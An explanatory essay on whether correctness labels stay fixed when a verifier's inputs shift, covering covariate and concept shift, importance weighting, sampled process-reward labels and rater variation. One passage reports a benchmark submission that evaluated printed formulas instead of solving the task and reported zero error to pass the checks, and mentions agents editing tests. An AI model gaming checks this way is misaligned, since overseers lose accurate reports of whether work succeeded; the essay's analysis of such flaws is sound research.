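# Does correctness given the output stay fixed when a verifier's inputs shift?

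## Verifiers, generators and the covariate shift assumption

A verifier is a program or trained model that judges the output of another model, the generator. For example, given a maths problem and a proposed solution, it accepts, rejects or scores the solution. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of many candidate answers and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where the generator is usually called the policy. The input X is everything the verifier bases its judgment on, normally the problem and the output. The label Y is the verdict the verifier should reach, such as correct or incorrect.

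In a well-known case from OpenAI, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a language model, the generator, on about 7,500 grade-school word problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem from it and marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these roughly 750,000 solutions to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, given the problem and the solution. At test time, the generator produced 100 candidates for each new problem and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved results about as much as using a model 30 times bigger.

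Suppose the developer switches to a newer generator but keeps the old verifier. This can easily happen because, as *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes, some pipelines train a verifier only on its own outputs or on those of one fixed generator. The newer generator might use algebra where the old one used step-by-step arithmetic, and make different mistakes, so the verifier's training data would include few solutions like these. According to the standard theory, the old labels are still informative about the new solutions as long as the probability that a solution is correct, given the problem and the solution, has not changed.

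### Covariate, concept and label shift

The assumption is easiest to see after splitting the joint distribution of inputs and labels into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) is the distribution of problems and solutions, and a new generator changes it. P(Y|X), the labelling rule, is the probability of each label for a given input. P₀ is the distribution under the old generator, and P₁ is the distribution under the new one.

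Under covariate shift, P₁(X) differs from P₀(X) while P₁(Y|X) equals P₀(Y|X). (A covariate is an input variable.) *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) still defines covariate shift this way. In the maths case, the newer model writes different solutions, but any particular solution has the same chance of being marked correct whichever model wrote it.

In concept shift, the labelling rule itself changes. If graders start requiring units in the final answer, a solution without units that passed last year now fails. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drinks, whose correct name depends on which part of the United States you are in.

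Label shift comes from splitting the joint distribution the other way, as P(Y) · P(X|Y). The proportion of correct solutions changes, but the distribution of solutions within the correct group and within the incorrect group stays the same. This assumption suits medical diagnosis, where a disease may become more common without changing its symptoms. It is a poor fit for a new generator, because the newer model's correct solutions would have to look like a random draw from the old model's correct solutions, and its mistakes like a random draw from the old mistakes. A rise in the share of correct answers is no evidence of label shift, because that share is the average of P(Y|X) over the inputs and can change under pure covariate shift.

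Covariate and label shift can also occur together. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) describe two classes that occupy separate ranges of a single number. If only how common each class is changes, the overall distribution of inputs changes, but the distribution within each class stays the same and every number still belongs to the same class.

The terminology is inconsistent, and one disagreement matters for verifiers. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) reserve "concept shift" (in problems where the input determines the label) for cases where P(Y|X) changes but P(X) does not. They classify cases where both change as "other" shifts and call them "impossible to solve". González and colleagues acknowledge that a real change of concept can come with a change in inputs, but they exclude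 such cases because nothing would remain constant to learn from. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), by contrast, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution.

Concept shift here means any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. The narrow definition requires P(X) to stay fixed, but a new generator nearly always changes P(X), so under that definition a verifier would almost never face concept shift, however much P(Y|X) changed. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) also uses the broader definition. It measures total shift by how much information an example gives about whether it came from the training or test data, and shows that this total is the sum of a covariate part and a concept part, which can both be above zero at once.

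### What the assumption buys

Old labels are useless on a new distribution without some assumption about how it relates to the old one. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates this with pictures of cats and dogs. If every label flipped while the pictures stayed the same, the pictures alone would not reveal the change. The covariate shift assumption rules this out, so a developer can reuse old labels to estimate how a verifier will perform on unlabelled outputs.

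The method is importance weighting, which researchers trace to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Let ℓ(X, Y) be any loss, such as 1 when the verifier's verdict is wrong and 0 when it is right. Let E₀ and E₁ be averages under the old and new distributions. Multiplying and dividing by the old joint distribution gives the first line below.

```
E₁[ ℓ(X,Y) ] = E₀[ ( P₁(X) · P₁(Y|X) ) / ( P₀(X) · P₀(Y|X) ) · ℓ(X,Y) ]

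             = E₀[ ( P₁(X) / P₀(X) ) · ℓ(X,Y) ]      ← P(Y|X) cancels here
```

The first line holds whether or not the labelling rule has changed, provided the denominator is never zero where the numerator is positive. The second line requires P₁(Y|X) = P₀(Y|X). The remaining ratio, w(X) = P₁(X)/P₀(X), is the importance weight and involves no labels.

In a simplified example, X records only whether a solution is arithmetic or algebraic. The verifier accepts every solution, so it errs whenever a solution is wrong.

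| Kind of solution | Share, old model | Share, newer model | Weight | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 10% |
| Algebraic | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 40% |

Of 100 labelled solutions from the old model, 80 are arithmetic and 20 are algebraic. The verifier misjudges 8 of each, so its error rate is 16%. The newer model's solutions are 30% arithmetic and 70% algebraic. Each mistake's weight is its type's share of the newer model's solutions divided by its share of the old model's. The weighted error rate on the newer model is therefore (8 × 0.375 + 8 × 3.5) / 100 = 31%, which requires no labelled solutions from that model. A direct calculation gives the same result (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%).

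Now suppose the labelling rule changes because the newer model is better at algebra, and only 10% of its algebraic solutions are wrong. The true error rate is 10%, but the weighted calculation still gives 31%, because it uses only old labels and the new mix of inputs. A verifier whose only input is the kind of solution can have this problem even when no individual solution has changed from right to wrong.

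The weights are often easy to obtain. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the identity to a reward model, a verifier whose scores serve as the training signal for the policy. A language model assigns a computable probability to each response, so they divide the current policy's probability by the original model's. Their data are pairs of responses with a human choice between them, and the probability of that choice cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Whether this cancellation is justified for preferences, as it is for a fixed fact about correctness, is a harder question. Where the generator's probabilities are unavailable, a developer can train a classifier to distinguish old outputs from new ones and convert its odds into weights.

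Importance weighting makes the estimate noisier. In the example, 20 algebraic solutions carry 70% of the total weight, so the 100 labels have an effective sample size of about 39 by the usual formula. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, importance weighting can be unstable in finite samples. One remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias.

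The arithmetic also shows that a verifier can get much worse even when the labelling rule stays fixed. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) appears to report a real instance. Its verifier, trained by reinforcement learning to judge repairs to code, rejected 91% of wrong programs when the errors were of familiar types and 84% when they were of types held out of training. The figure fell to 79% for errors from an excluded generator and to 74% for natural mistakes by independent systems. The coding issues were the same throughout the test, and whether a program is wrong does not depend on whether the system that wrote it is familiar. The verifier had not simply become strict, since it still accepted 78% of correct alternatives in the last group.

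Other verifiers hold up better when the generator changes. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) learns small sets of executable checks from the outputs of one model, GPT-4.1, and runs them on outputs from a different base model. The checks often still worked, raising F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) by up to 54.4 points. However, results varied more than they did on GPT-4.1's own outputs, and the largest gain is a poor guide to the typical one.

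### Overlap

Besides a fixed labelling rule, importance weighting requires overlap, which means that every kind of input the newer generator produces must have had some chance of appearing in the old data. Where this condition fails, P₀(X) is zero but P₁(X) is not, so the weight is infinite.

In a variant of the example, the newer model writes 20% of its solutions as short computer programs, which the old model never did. Another 20% are arithmetic and 60% are algebraic. The arithmetic and algebraic solutions contribute 2 + 24 = 26 percentage points to the error of the accept-everything verifier. Its total error is 26% if all the programs are right and 46% if they are all wrong. Both possibilities fit the old data, which contain no programs. Even if the rule for judging programs never changed, a verifier could not learn it from the old labels.

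Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, states this formally. If the new distribution gives weight to a region where the old one has none, the shared rule exists there but can't be learned from the training data. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, add that a conditional probability has a definite value only where its inputs can occur, so P₀(Y|X) can take any value outside the old data. The usual measure of concept shift, the average gap between the old rule and the new one, therefore has no definite value either. For the computer programs, this means the old data can't even show whether the rule has changed. Chen and Xia's own measure avoids the problem by comparing the rules mostly at neighbouring inputs, but "neighbouring" is hard to define sensibly in maths, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

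Language models satisfy the condition in theory because, as Ackermann and colleagues note, the softmax function that produces a model's output probabilities gives every possible response a probability above zero. This wouldn't reassure me much if the response were rare enough.

If the old model produces a style of solution once in a million samples, there is close to an even chance that the style never appears among 750,000 labelled solutions. If the newer model uses it half the time, its weight is 500,000. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so a weight ten times larger needs about a hundred times as many labels to keep the same bound.

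*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) assumes that the reward model's training data cover the policy's outputs, and uses a coverage coefficient to measure how far the policy has moved from those data. The coefficient multiplies the reward model's error, so a small average error in training can become large when the policy favours outputs that were rare in the training data.

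### What "invariant" can mean

People who call a verifier's task invariant may have any of three things in mind, and the maths case pulls them apart.

For a word problem with one right answer, the correctness of each output seems to be fixed, because the same solution is correct or incorrect no matter which model writes it. This is less obvious for tasks where correctness depends partly on something outside the text.

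A developer also has to ask whether the collected label is fixed, since it can differ from the truth. Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions by their final answers alone, and they acknowledge that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. Under this rule, the same solution always gets the same label. But when Y is supposed to mean sound reasoning, more labels will be wrong if a newer model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning more often. Human preference labels may also depend on who gave them and what the alternative was.

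Finally, the relation between the verifier's features and correctness can change even when the correctness of each solution does not. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier worked remarkably well with a large generator, and they suspected that it was often using "relatively coarse heuristics" to sort the solutions of a given generator. If neat layout tended to accompany correct answers in the old model's work, but the newer model lays out every solution neatly, a verifier that relies on neatness will accept bad solutions it would once have rejected.

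## When correctness is fixed by the output

For some problems, the output alone determines whether it is correct. The product of 17 and 24 is 408, so the output "408" is correct whichever model wrote it, even if one model gives it every time and another only once in a million samples.

Let g(x) be 1 when the input x, meaning the problem and the output together, is correct, and 0 when it is not. If the label Y always equals g(X), then for any input that a generator can produce:

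```
P(Y=1 | X=x) = P(X=x and Y=1) / P(X=x)

             = P(X=x) · g(x) / P(X=x)

             = g(x)
```

The generator affects only P(X=x), which cancels. The labelling rule is therefore 0 or 1 for every input and the same for every generator, so any change of generator, however large, is a covariate shift. Tasche includes this among the simplest cases in his analysis, because when the input determines the class, every possible new distribution is related to the old one by covariate shift.

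Dive into Deep Learning points out that a deterministic label satisfies the covariate shift assumption even when the label causes the input. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. A generator trained to give right answers could be seen as resembling the disease case, because the right answer helped to shape the output, but the covariate shift assumption still holds because the output determines whether it is correct.

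### The causal argument

Few real labels are perfectly deterministic, since human graders make mistakes and automatic checks sometimes time out. A causal argument extends the invariance to these noisier labels. Amos Storkey described the covariate shift case in the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela's *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), and *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) places it in a broader account.

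Schölkopf and colleagues write an effect as E = φ(C, N), where C is the cause, N is random noise independent of C, and φ is the mechanism that produces the effect from them. For a verifier, C is the problem and output, φ is the marking procedure, and N covers the graders' mistakes. They assume that the mechanism carries no information about the distribution of causes, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. In their example, genetic sequences differ between species, but the cellular machinery that splices them has stayed much the same, so a model of splicing learned on one species has a good chance of working on another.

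If graders mis-mark 5% of solutions at random, P(Y=1|X) still doesn't depend on which generator produced the solution. It is 0.95 for a correct solution and 0.05 for an incorrect one.

This argument is weaker than the deterministic one. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that they prove no theorems. They argue that a change in the inputs gives no reason to expect a change in the rule. That is a sensible default, but particular facts can override it, and they credit Storkey with describing two cases in which the inputs and the rule change together.

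Selecting records by their label can change a solution's apparent chance of passing when graders disagree about it. Suppose graders pass a borderline solution in 50 of 100 markings, and the developer then deletes half of the rejections to save space. The records now contain 50 passes and 25 rejections, so the apparent chance of passing has risen from 50% to 67%. The same deletion could not affect a solution that always passes or always fails, because its remaining markings would all agree.

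The other is a common cause of the inputs and the labels. If a company rewrites its marking guide and uses it both to retrain its graders and to train its next generator, the outputs and the rule will change together. Anyone comparing the data before and after would see both changes, even though the generator did not change the rule.

Applying either argument to a real verifier requires three assumptions, each of which can fail in practice: the input includes everything that determines correctness, the recorded label is actual correctness, and producing an output does not change whatever checks it.

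### What the input leaves out

Suppose correctness depends on the input X and on something else, S, that the verifier never sees. The labelling rule is then an average over the possible values of S:

P(Y=1 | X=x) = Σₛ P(S=s | X=x) · g(x, s)

Every term g(x, s) is still 0 or 1. But the average can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and it changes if the distribution of S changes.

An incomplete specification can make it impossible to tell from the specification and the output alone whether the output is correct. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, built ReviveBench, a benchmark in which coding agents repair old software or write engineering and business programs from a specification, and hidden test programs grade the results. In one task, three models independently produced the same foreign-currency figures, and all three contradicted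 the reference answer. The reference used a scale factor that the specification did not define, so nobody could have worked out from the specification and the figures that they would be marked wrong.

This isn't quite a counterexample to the invariance, though I expect most people would take it as one. The same reference graded every model, so the same figures got the same verdict whichever model produced them. The scale factor belonged to the task, and the task is part of X. The rule was fixed, although no one could have inferred it from the specification. It would change only if someone corrected the reference or used a second one alongside it.

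ReviveBench's procedure for repairs follows this distinction. When its builders correct a test without changing the specification, they re-score the existing outputs, but when a correction adds information to the specification, they run the agents again. In the notation above, correcting the test changes Y. Adding to the specification changes X, so the old outputs were produced for a different specification.

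The missing information can be hard to find, because agreement between independent programs is a useful warning that something is wrong with a task but doesn't show what. In another task, four candidates all arrived at the same number, which differed from the reference answer, yet the reference was correct. The code that produced the reference fixed a polygon with crossing edges before calculating its area, while the grading code left the polygon as it was, so the two used different conventions.

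The invariance fails when a fact omitted from the input changes over time. For example, the correct answer to "How many member states does the European Union have?" was 28 in 2019 and became 27 when the United Kingdom left on 31 January 2020. If the input contains only the question and the answer, then P(Y=1|X) for the answer "27" was 0 in 2019 and 1 in 2021. A developer who later replaces the generator may well find that P(Y=1|X) has also changed, even though the replacement didn't cause the change.

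Adding the date to the input makes correctness a function of the input again, which restores the invariance and turns the concept shift into a covariate shift. But the developer still can't correct for the shift without new labels or outside knowledge of what changed. The labels from 2019 cover no inputs dated 2021, so there is no overlap, and the old data can't show how the rule applies to the new dates.

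The same reply can be made about every omitted fact, which makes the invariance hard to refute but also less useful than it first appears. Tasche remarks that justifying covariate shift on causal grounds may require so many inputs that estimating the rule becomes laborious. For a question about current events, the full input might have to include much of the state of the world.

### Labels that differ from correctness

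The recorded label can also be a fixed function of the input without measuring correctness. Suppose a solution simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The answer is right but the reasoning is invalid, so a check of the final answer passes the solution while a check of the reasoning fails it.

As with the final-answer labels of Cobbe and colleagues, a new generator doesn't change the rule for judging final answers or the rule for judging reasoning, but it can change how often the two disagree. If the share of right answers that rest on bad reasoning rose from 5% to 20%, importance weighting would not reveal the increase. It would still correctly estimate how well the verifier predicts final answers, but that isn't what the developer wanted to know.

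Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that even strong language models regularly reach correct answers through invented or faulty steps. Final-answer labels can still train a useful verifier of final answers, but problems arise when people later treat those labels as judgments of something else, such as the reasoning steps.

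Sometimes the check is wrong. Liu and colleagues logged 28 defects in ReviveBench's grading, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, they had at first blamed the model. When they solved each task by the method its specification prescribed, they found four tolerances that method could not meet, so an agent that did exactly as asked would have failed. These defects came from one team auditing its own benchmark, so the counts are weak evidence of how common such errors are elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also note that an earlier audit of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software issues, found weak tests and leaked solutions.

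The two errors in the other direction, where graders could accept faulty work, are more instructive. In one task, three grading criteria required an agent to pass at least 90% of cases. There were 13 circuit designs, so an agent could get full marks with 12 passes even if the checker had proved the other circuit wrong. Another task asked for a fluid-dynamics solver, and the test program read one of its accuracy figures from the candidate's own report. A 134-line program evaluated formulas printed in the specification instead of solving anything, and reported the error as zero. It passed every check once the researchers had renamed one of its output fields.

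A defective check still applies a fixed rule, so a verifier trained to predict whether a program passes it has a fixed target. The old labels remain good evidence of whether a program passes the check, but reweighting them won't make them good evidence of whether the program works.

The target does change when someone repairs the check. Affected outputs then get new labels while the generator stays the same, so this is pure concept shift. If the check is executable, the developer can relabel stored outputs by running the corrected version on them, which takes far less work than relabelling by hand.

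### Outputs that change the checker

So far, the checker has stayed the same until each output arrived. But programs and agents can act on their environment, which often includes the checker.

A task might ask for a program that adds one customer to a database of 100. The checker runs the program and passes it if the database then has 101 customers. If nobody resets the database between runs, the first copy of the program passes, but an identical second copy leaves 102 customers and fails. The same text gets a different label depending on what ran earlier, so a generator that makes more attempts per task would change P(Y|X).

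In theory, the remedy is to treat the checker's state as part of the input. The output and the state together then determine the label, so the deterministic result applies again. In practice, people rarely record the full state, and a new generator may put the checker into a state that never occurred in the old data. If an agent can edit the tests, for instance, the developer also has to decide whether "correct" means passing the original tests or the edited ones.

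It's usually easier to hold the state constant. ReviveBench runs every attempt in its own environment, hides the grading program from the agent, and records whether the agent altered the software's original tests or reached outside its workspace. In the customer example, resetting the database before each run would hold the state constant. The invariance then comes from how the system was built and lasts only as long as the isolation does.

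### Step labels estimated by sampling

A labelling rule can depend on a model without anyone intending it to, as in the most common way of labelling the steps of a mathematical solution. A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the whole solution. Training a process reward model requires a label for every step, and paying people to write them is expensive.

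Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) popularised an automatic substitute in *Math-Shepherd*. They cut a solution off after a given step and asked a second language model, the completer, to finish it several times. The step's soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the known right answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. They used 8 completions per step and labelled roughly 440,000 solutions.

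Suppose two completers continue from the same step:

| | Weaker completer | Stronger completer |
|---|---|---|
| Completions that reach the right answer | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Soft label | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Hard label | 1 | 1 |

The problem, the earlier steps and the step itself are identical, so X has not changed, but the soft label has more than tripled. The soft label estimates q(x), the chance that a completer reaches the right answer from the partial solution x, and q depends on both the completer and the step.

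Some of the gap could be due to chance. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that with so few completions, repeating the procedure could give a different count. If the two completers had the same chance of success, a split at least as lopsided as 2 against 7 would still occur about 4% of the time. That is unlikely for any one step, but it would happen often in a dataset of a million steps. Drawing more completions reduces this noise, but if the completers' true success rates differ, the labels will converge to different numbers.

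Hard labels agree in this example, as they usually do when both completers succeed reasonably often, but they are more likely to differ when one completer rarely succeeds. With 8 completions, the chance of a hard label of 1 is 1 − (1 − q)⁸, where q is the completer's success rate. That chance is 90% when q is 25% and 34% when q is 5%.

The formula also helps to explain an odd result in *Math-Shepherd*. Shao and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels from their largest completer matched the human labels 86% of the time with 4 completions, but less often with more. Suppose a step is wrong but the completer recovers from it 5% of the time. The step will be hard-labelled as good in 34% of cases with 8 completions and in 96% of cases with 64. More sampling makes the soft label a better estimate of q, but it also makes a wrong step more likely to get a good hard label.

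Whether any of this counts as an error depends on what the label is meant to measure. Shao and colleagues defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and their labels measure that potential. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a process reward model, which scores whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will end well. A step's value depends on the solver that finishes the solution, just as a chess position can be winning for a grandmaster and lost for a beginner. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges that researchers use "process reward model" for both.

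If the label is supposed to mean that the step is correct, the completer's ability can make the label wrong in either direction. A weak completer may fail after a correct step, a problem *GenPRM* (2025) reports on hard questions. A strong completer may correct an earlier mistake, which makes the mistaken step look good. A completer can also reach the right answer by an invalid route, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out.

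In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) checked sampled labels from four completers against 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first mistake. Labels that placed the mistake too early were concentrated on questions the completer could rarely solve. For the stronger of the two models they compared in detail, labels that placed the mistake too late were concentrated on questions the model usually solved. One would expect both patterns if the labels partly measure the completer.

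Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, state that the correctness of a step should not depend on the model used to sample completions. They compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 66.5%, and F1 ranged from 0.52 to 0.70. These figures may understate or overstate how much the labeling rule changes between completers, since two completers with similar accuracy can be wrong about different steps. They do show that the choice of completer matters and that none of the seven came close to matching the human labels.

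Bigger completers weren't reliably better either. In tests by Xie and colleagues, a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.55, while a mathematical model with 1.5 billion had 0.70. Shao and colleagues had found that larger completers gave better labels, but they used older models and easier problems. Newer models' tendency to correct themselves is a plausible reason for the reversal, though the models also differ in their training.

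How much the labelling method affects the finished verifier depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by sampling completions and once by asking a large language model to judge each step. They trained a verifier on each set of labels and tested how well it found the first mistake in a solution. The verifier trained on labels from sampled completions had an average F1 of 40.1, compared with 46.5 for the one trained on the judge's labels. A third verifier, trained on about 264,000 human-labelled samples, reached 56.5, but its training solutions also differed, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

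The order changed when the verifiers picked the best of eight solutions and the researchers marked only the final answer. The sampled labels then came first, averaging 65.9% against 64.9% for the human labels. The differences are small, and simple majority voting beat all the verifiers at 66.2%. Still, this is roughly what one would expect, because labels that estimate the chance of a right answer are better suited to predicting final answers than to locating mistakes.

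If a developer changes the generator but keeps the same completer, only the partial solutions that need labels change, and the labelling rule stays fixed. Shao and colleagues worked this way, using one completer for solutions from models of two sizes. Ding and colleagues instead used the same model to write and complete the solutions, which let them reuse some of their calculations. Upgrading that model changes both the inputs and the labelling rule, so the result is not a covariate shift, even though the correctness of each step stays the same.

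Counting the completer as part of the input formally restores the invariance, much as adding the date did for the European Union question, but the verifier then needs information about which completer's chance of success it is predicting. Ding and colleagues instead try to remove the dependence by dividing each soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole question and capping the result at 1. If the weaker completer in the table solves the question 25% of the time from scratch and the stronger one 87.5% of the time, both labels become 1. This works when a completer's weakness lowers its success by the same proportion after every step, but less well when only the stronger model can recover from a mistake. If a wrong step leaves the weaker model with a 5% chance of success and the stronger one with a 60% chance, the corrected labels are 0.2 and about 0.69.

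Xie and colleagues use a language model to discount those recoveries. The model reads each successful completion, and any that explicitly corrects the step under test no longer counts as a success. With one such judge, the range of F1 across the seven completers narrowed from 0.52–0.70 to 0.68–0.73. This is encouraging evidence that self-correction causes much of the dependence on the completer. The labels became more alike, but their accuracy remained below 70%.

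Correctness can stay fixed only where it is defined, and its meaning may be unclear after the first mistake in a solution. Even a perfect annotator might not know whether to label a later step correct if it follows validly from a false result. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues discard the steps after the first one labelled wrong, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* defines its labels by the position of the first mistake.

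### A fixed rule can still be unknown

Suppose a problem asks whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and a generator answers "yes". This is Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted. The answer is still either correct or incorrect, so P(Y=1|X) is 0 or 1 and is the same for every generator.

The deterministic result concerns what the input determines and ignores how much work it would take to find out. Tasche's general analysis sets aside inputs that already determine the class, since in his framework there would be nothing left to predict. But a real verifier has limited time and ability, so even when the text of a long proof or a large program completely determines whether it is correct, the verifier may do little better than guess.

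The labelling rule marks such a proof as either correct or incorrect, so a verifier's score of 0.7 does not represent the rule. At best, the score is the proportion of correct proofs among those the verifier cannot distinguish from this one. That proportion can change with the generator if the verifier uses only part of the input, because the probability of correctness given that part can change even when correctness given the whole input stays fixed.

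Schölkopf and colleagues warn that under covariate shift, even if the true rule is the same for old and new inputs, a model trained on limited data tends to learn a simple function that fits well where the old inputs were common. That function may fit badly where the new inputs are. For example, a verifier trained on short proofs can be nearly perfect on them and still fail on long ones.

Their account also implies that unlabelled outputs are of limited help. When the input causes the label, the distribution of inputs contains no information about the rule that maps inputs to labels. A developer could collect a million proofs from the new generator, learn precisely which kinds of proof the verifier will face, and use that to reweight old labels where the two generators overlap, but would not learn whether any of the new proofs were valid.

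## Whether a preference judgment is fixed by the output

Covariate shift requires only that the chance of each verdict, given the input, stays the same. Preferences can meet this condition even when two people read the same pair of answers and choose differently.

When a rater compares two answers to a question, the input X is the question and both answers, and Y is 1 if the rater prefers the first answer. If the developer always draws raters at random from the same pool and gives them the same instructions and information, then each pair has a fixed chance of getting Y = 1, such as 80% for one pair and 55% for another. A new generator changes which pairs the raters see, but it doesn't change the chance for any given pair. This is the same causal argument as for noisy grading, with the choice of rater and the rater's mood counted as noise.

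Unreliable labels don't prove that the rule has changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and favoured the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. A fixed rule could produce this result. If, ignoring ties, each vote independently has an 80% chance of going to the pair's more popular answer, the two votes will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

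A longer gap between ratings leaves the same ambiguity. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate one research idea twice, a median of 23 days apart. Individual scores varied so much that one person's score, on a scale from 0 to 10, would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise. The average rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so it may not have changed at all. The weight the researchers gave to originality, feasibility and the other criteria stayed stable. Noisy raters with a fixed rule would explain the ratings about as well as the drift described in the title.

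The rule linking outputs to preference judgments can stay fixed when the generator changes and still be worthless. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examine the human judgments behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. They accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but usable preference, and contrast this with a "non-attitude", where a person has no opinion but answers anyway to be cooperative. A rater who tosses a coin has a 50% chance of preferring either answer, whichever generator wrote them, so the rule is invariant but nobody could learn anything from it.

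They also warn that answers can depend on wording or on the order of presentation. The average rule stays fixed if the developer randomises the order in the same way every time, but it may change if a redesigned interface starts showing the newer model's answer first. The case for invariance therefore depends on the raters, the instructions and the information staying the same.

### Who rates

Suppose 20% of experts and 80% of lay raters would approve of a certain medical answer, because it is clear and reassuring but leaves out a risk that only experts notice. Let R be the type of rater. The chance of approval is an average over the types:

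```
P(Y=1 | X=x) = Σᵣ P(R=r | X=x) · P(Y=1 | X=x, R=r)

Half experts, half lay raters:   0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%

One expert to nine lay raters:   0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 80% = 74%
```

The answer is the same and no rater has changed their mind, but the approval rate has risen from 50% to 74%. If the developer doesn't record who rated what, the change is concept shift.

The mix of raters can depend on what is being rated without causing a problem. If a company always sends code to programmers and poems to writers, the rule stays fixed because the same output always goes to the same kind of person. The problem arises when the same output would now go to a different kind of person. This might happen because the company hires a cheaper labelling firm when it launches a new model. The new model might also change the rater mix itself by attracting users with different tastes, whose thumbs-up clicks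 then become the labels.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls unrecorded influences of this kind "hidden context", a term that covers both raters' irrationality and differences in what they want. Real groups of raters disagree systematically. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), 238 ordinary participants split fairly evenly between two versions of some survey questions, while most of the 13 experts chose the same version for all three questions. Thirteen is a small group, but changing the share of experts in a sample like this would change the overall vote.

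In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated the same 60 emotional-support responses from chatbots. They agreed well on how soothing they were (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) but much less on how far the responses endorsed the user's view (0.40). The average lay rating matched the average expert rating only moderately, at 0.53 for soothing and 0.41 for endorsing. So the size of the problem depends on both the question and the raters, and on some questions even an expert verdict would depend on which expert the developer asked.

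Some of this disagreement may come from raters interpreting the question differently rather than from different preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Repeating the questions wouldn't expose this problem, because each rater might answer consistently. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those reversals could be close votes that any smaller panel might have overturned, but the average rating also shifted by over 13 points out of 100, a large change from removing raters alone.

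### What standard they apply

Even the same raters may change their standards over time. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. Nine industry practitioners used it on a task in which GPT-3.5-Turbo picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. They each had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they graded outputs and chose criteria.

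Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required every item the model extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items were. An output listing "Nike", "Serena Williams" and "shoes" would fail under their original rule and pass under the revised one. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift".

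Criteria drift matters more for verifiers than an ordinary change of mind would, because these graders changed their standard in response to the outputs they saw. The causal argument assumed that the marking procedure did not depend on which outputs appeared. A newer generator that makes unfamiliar mistakes could therefore change the labelling rule, by leading graders to write different criteria that would also apply to old outputs.

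It is harder to say how often this happens. The study had nine participants, one main task and no comparison group, and it did not measure how many outputs would have received a different grade later. Even consistent grades wouldn't show that participants' judgments had stayed the same, since one participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, simply to match their earlier grades.

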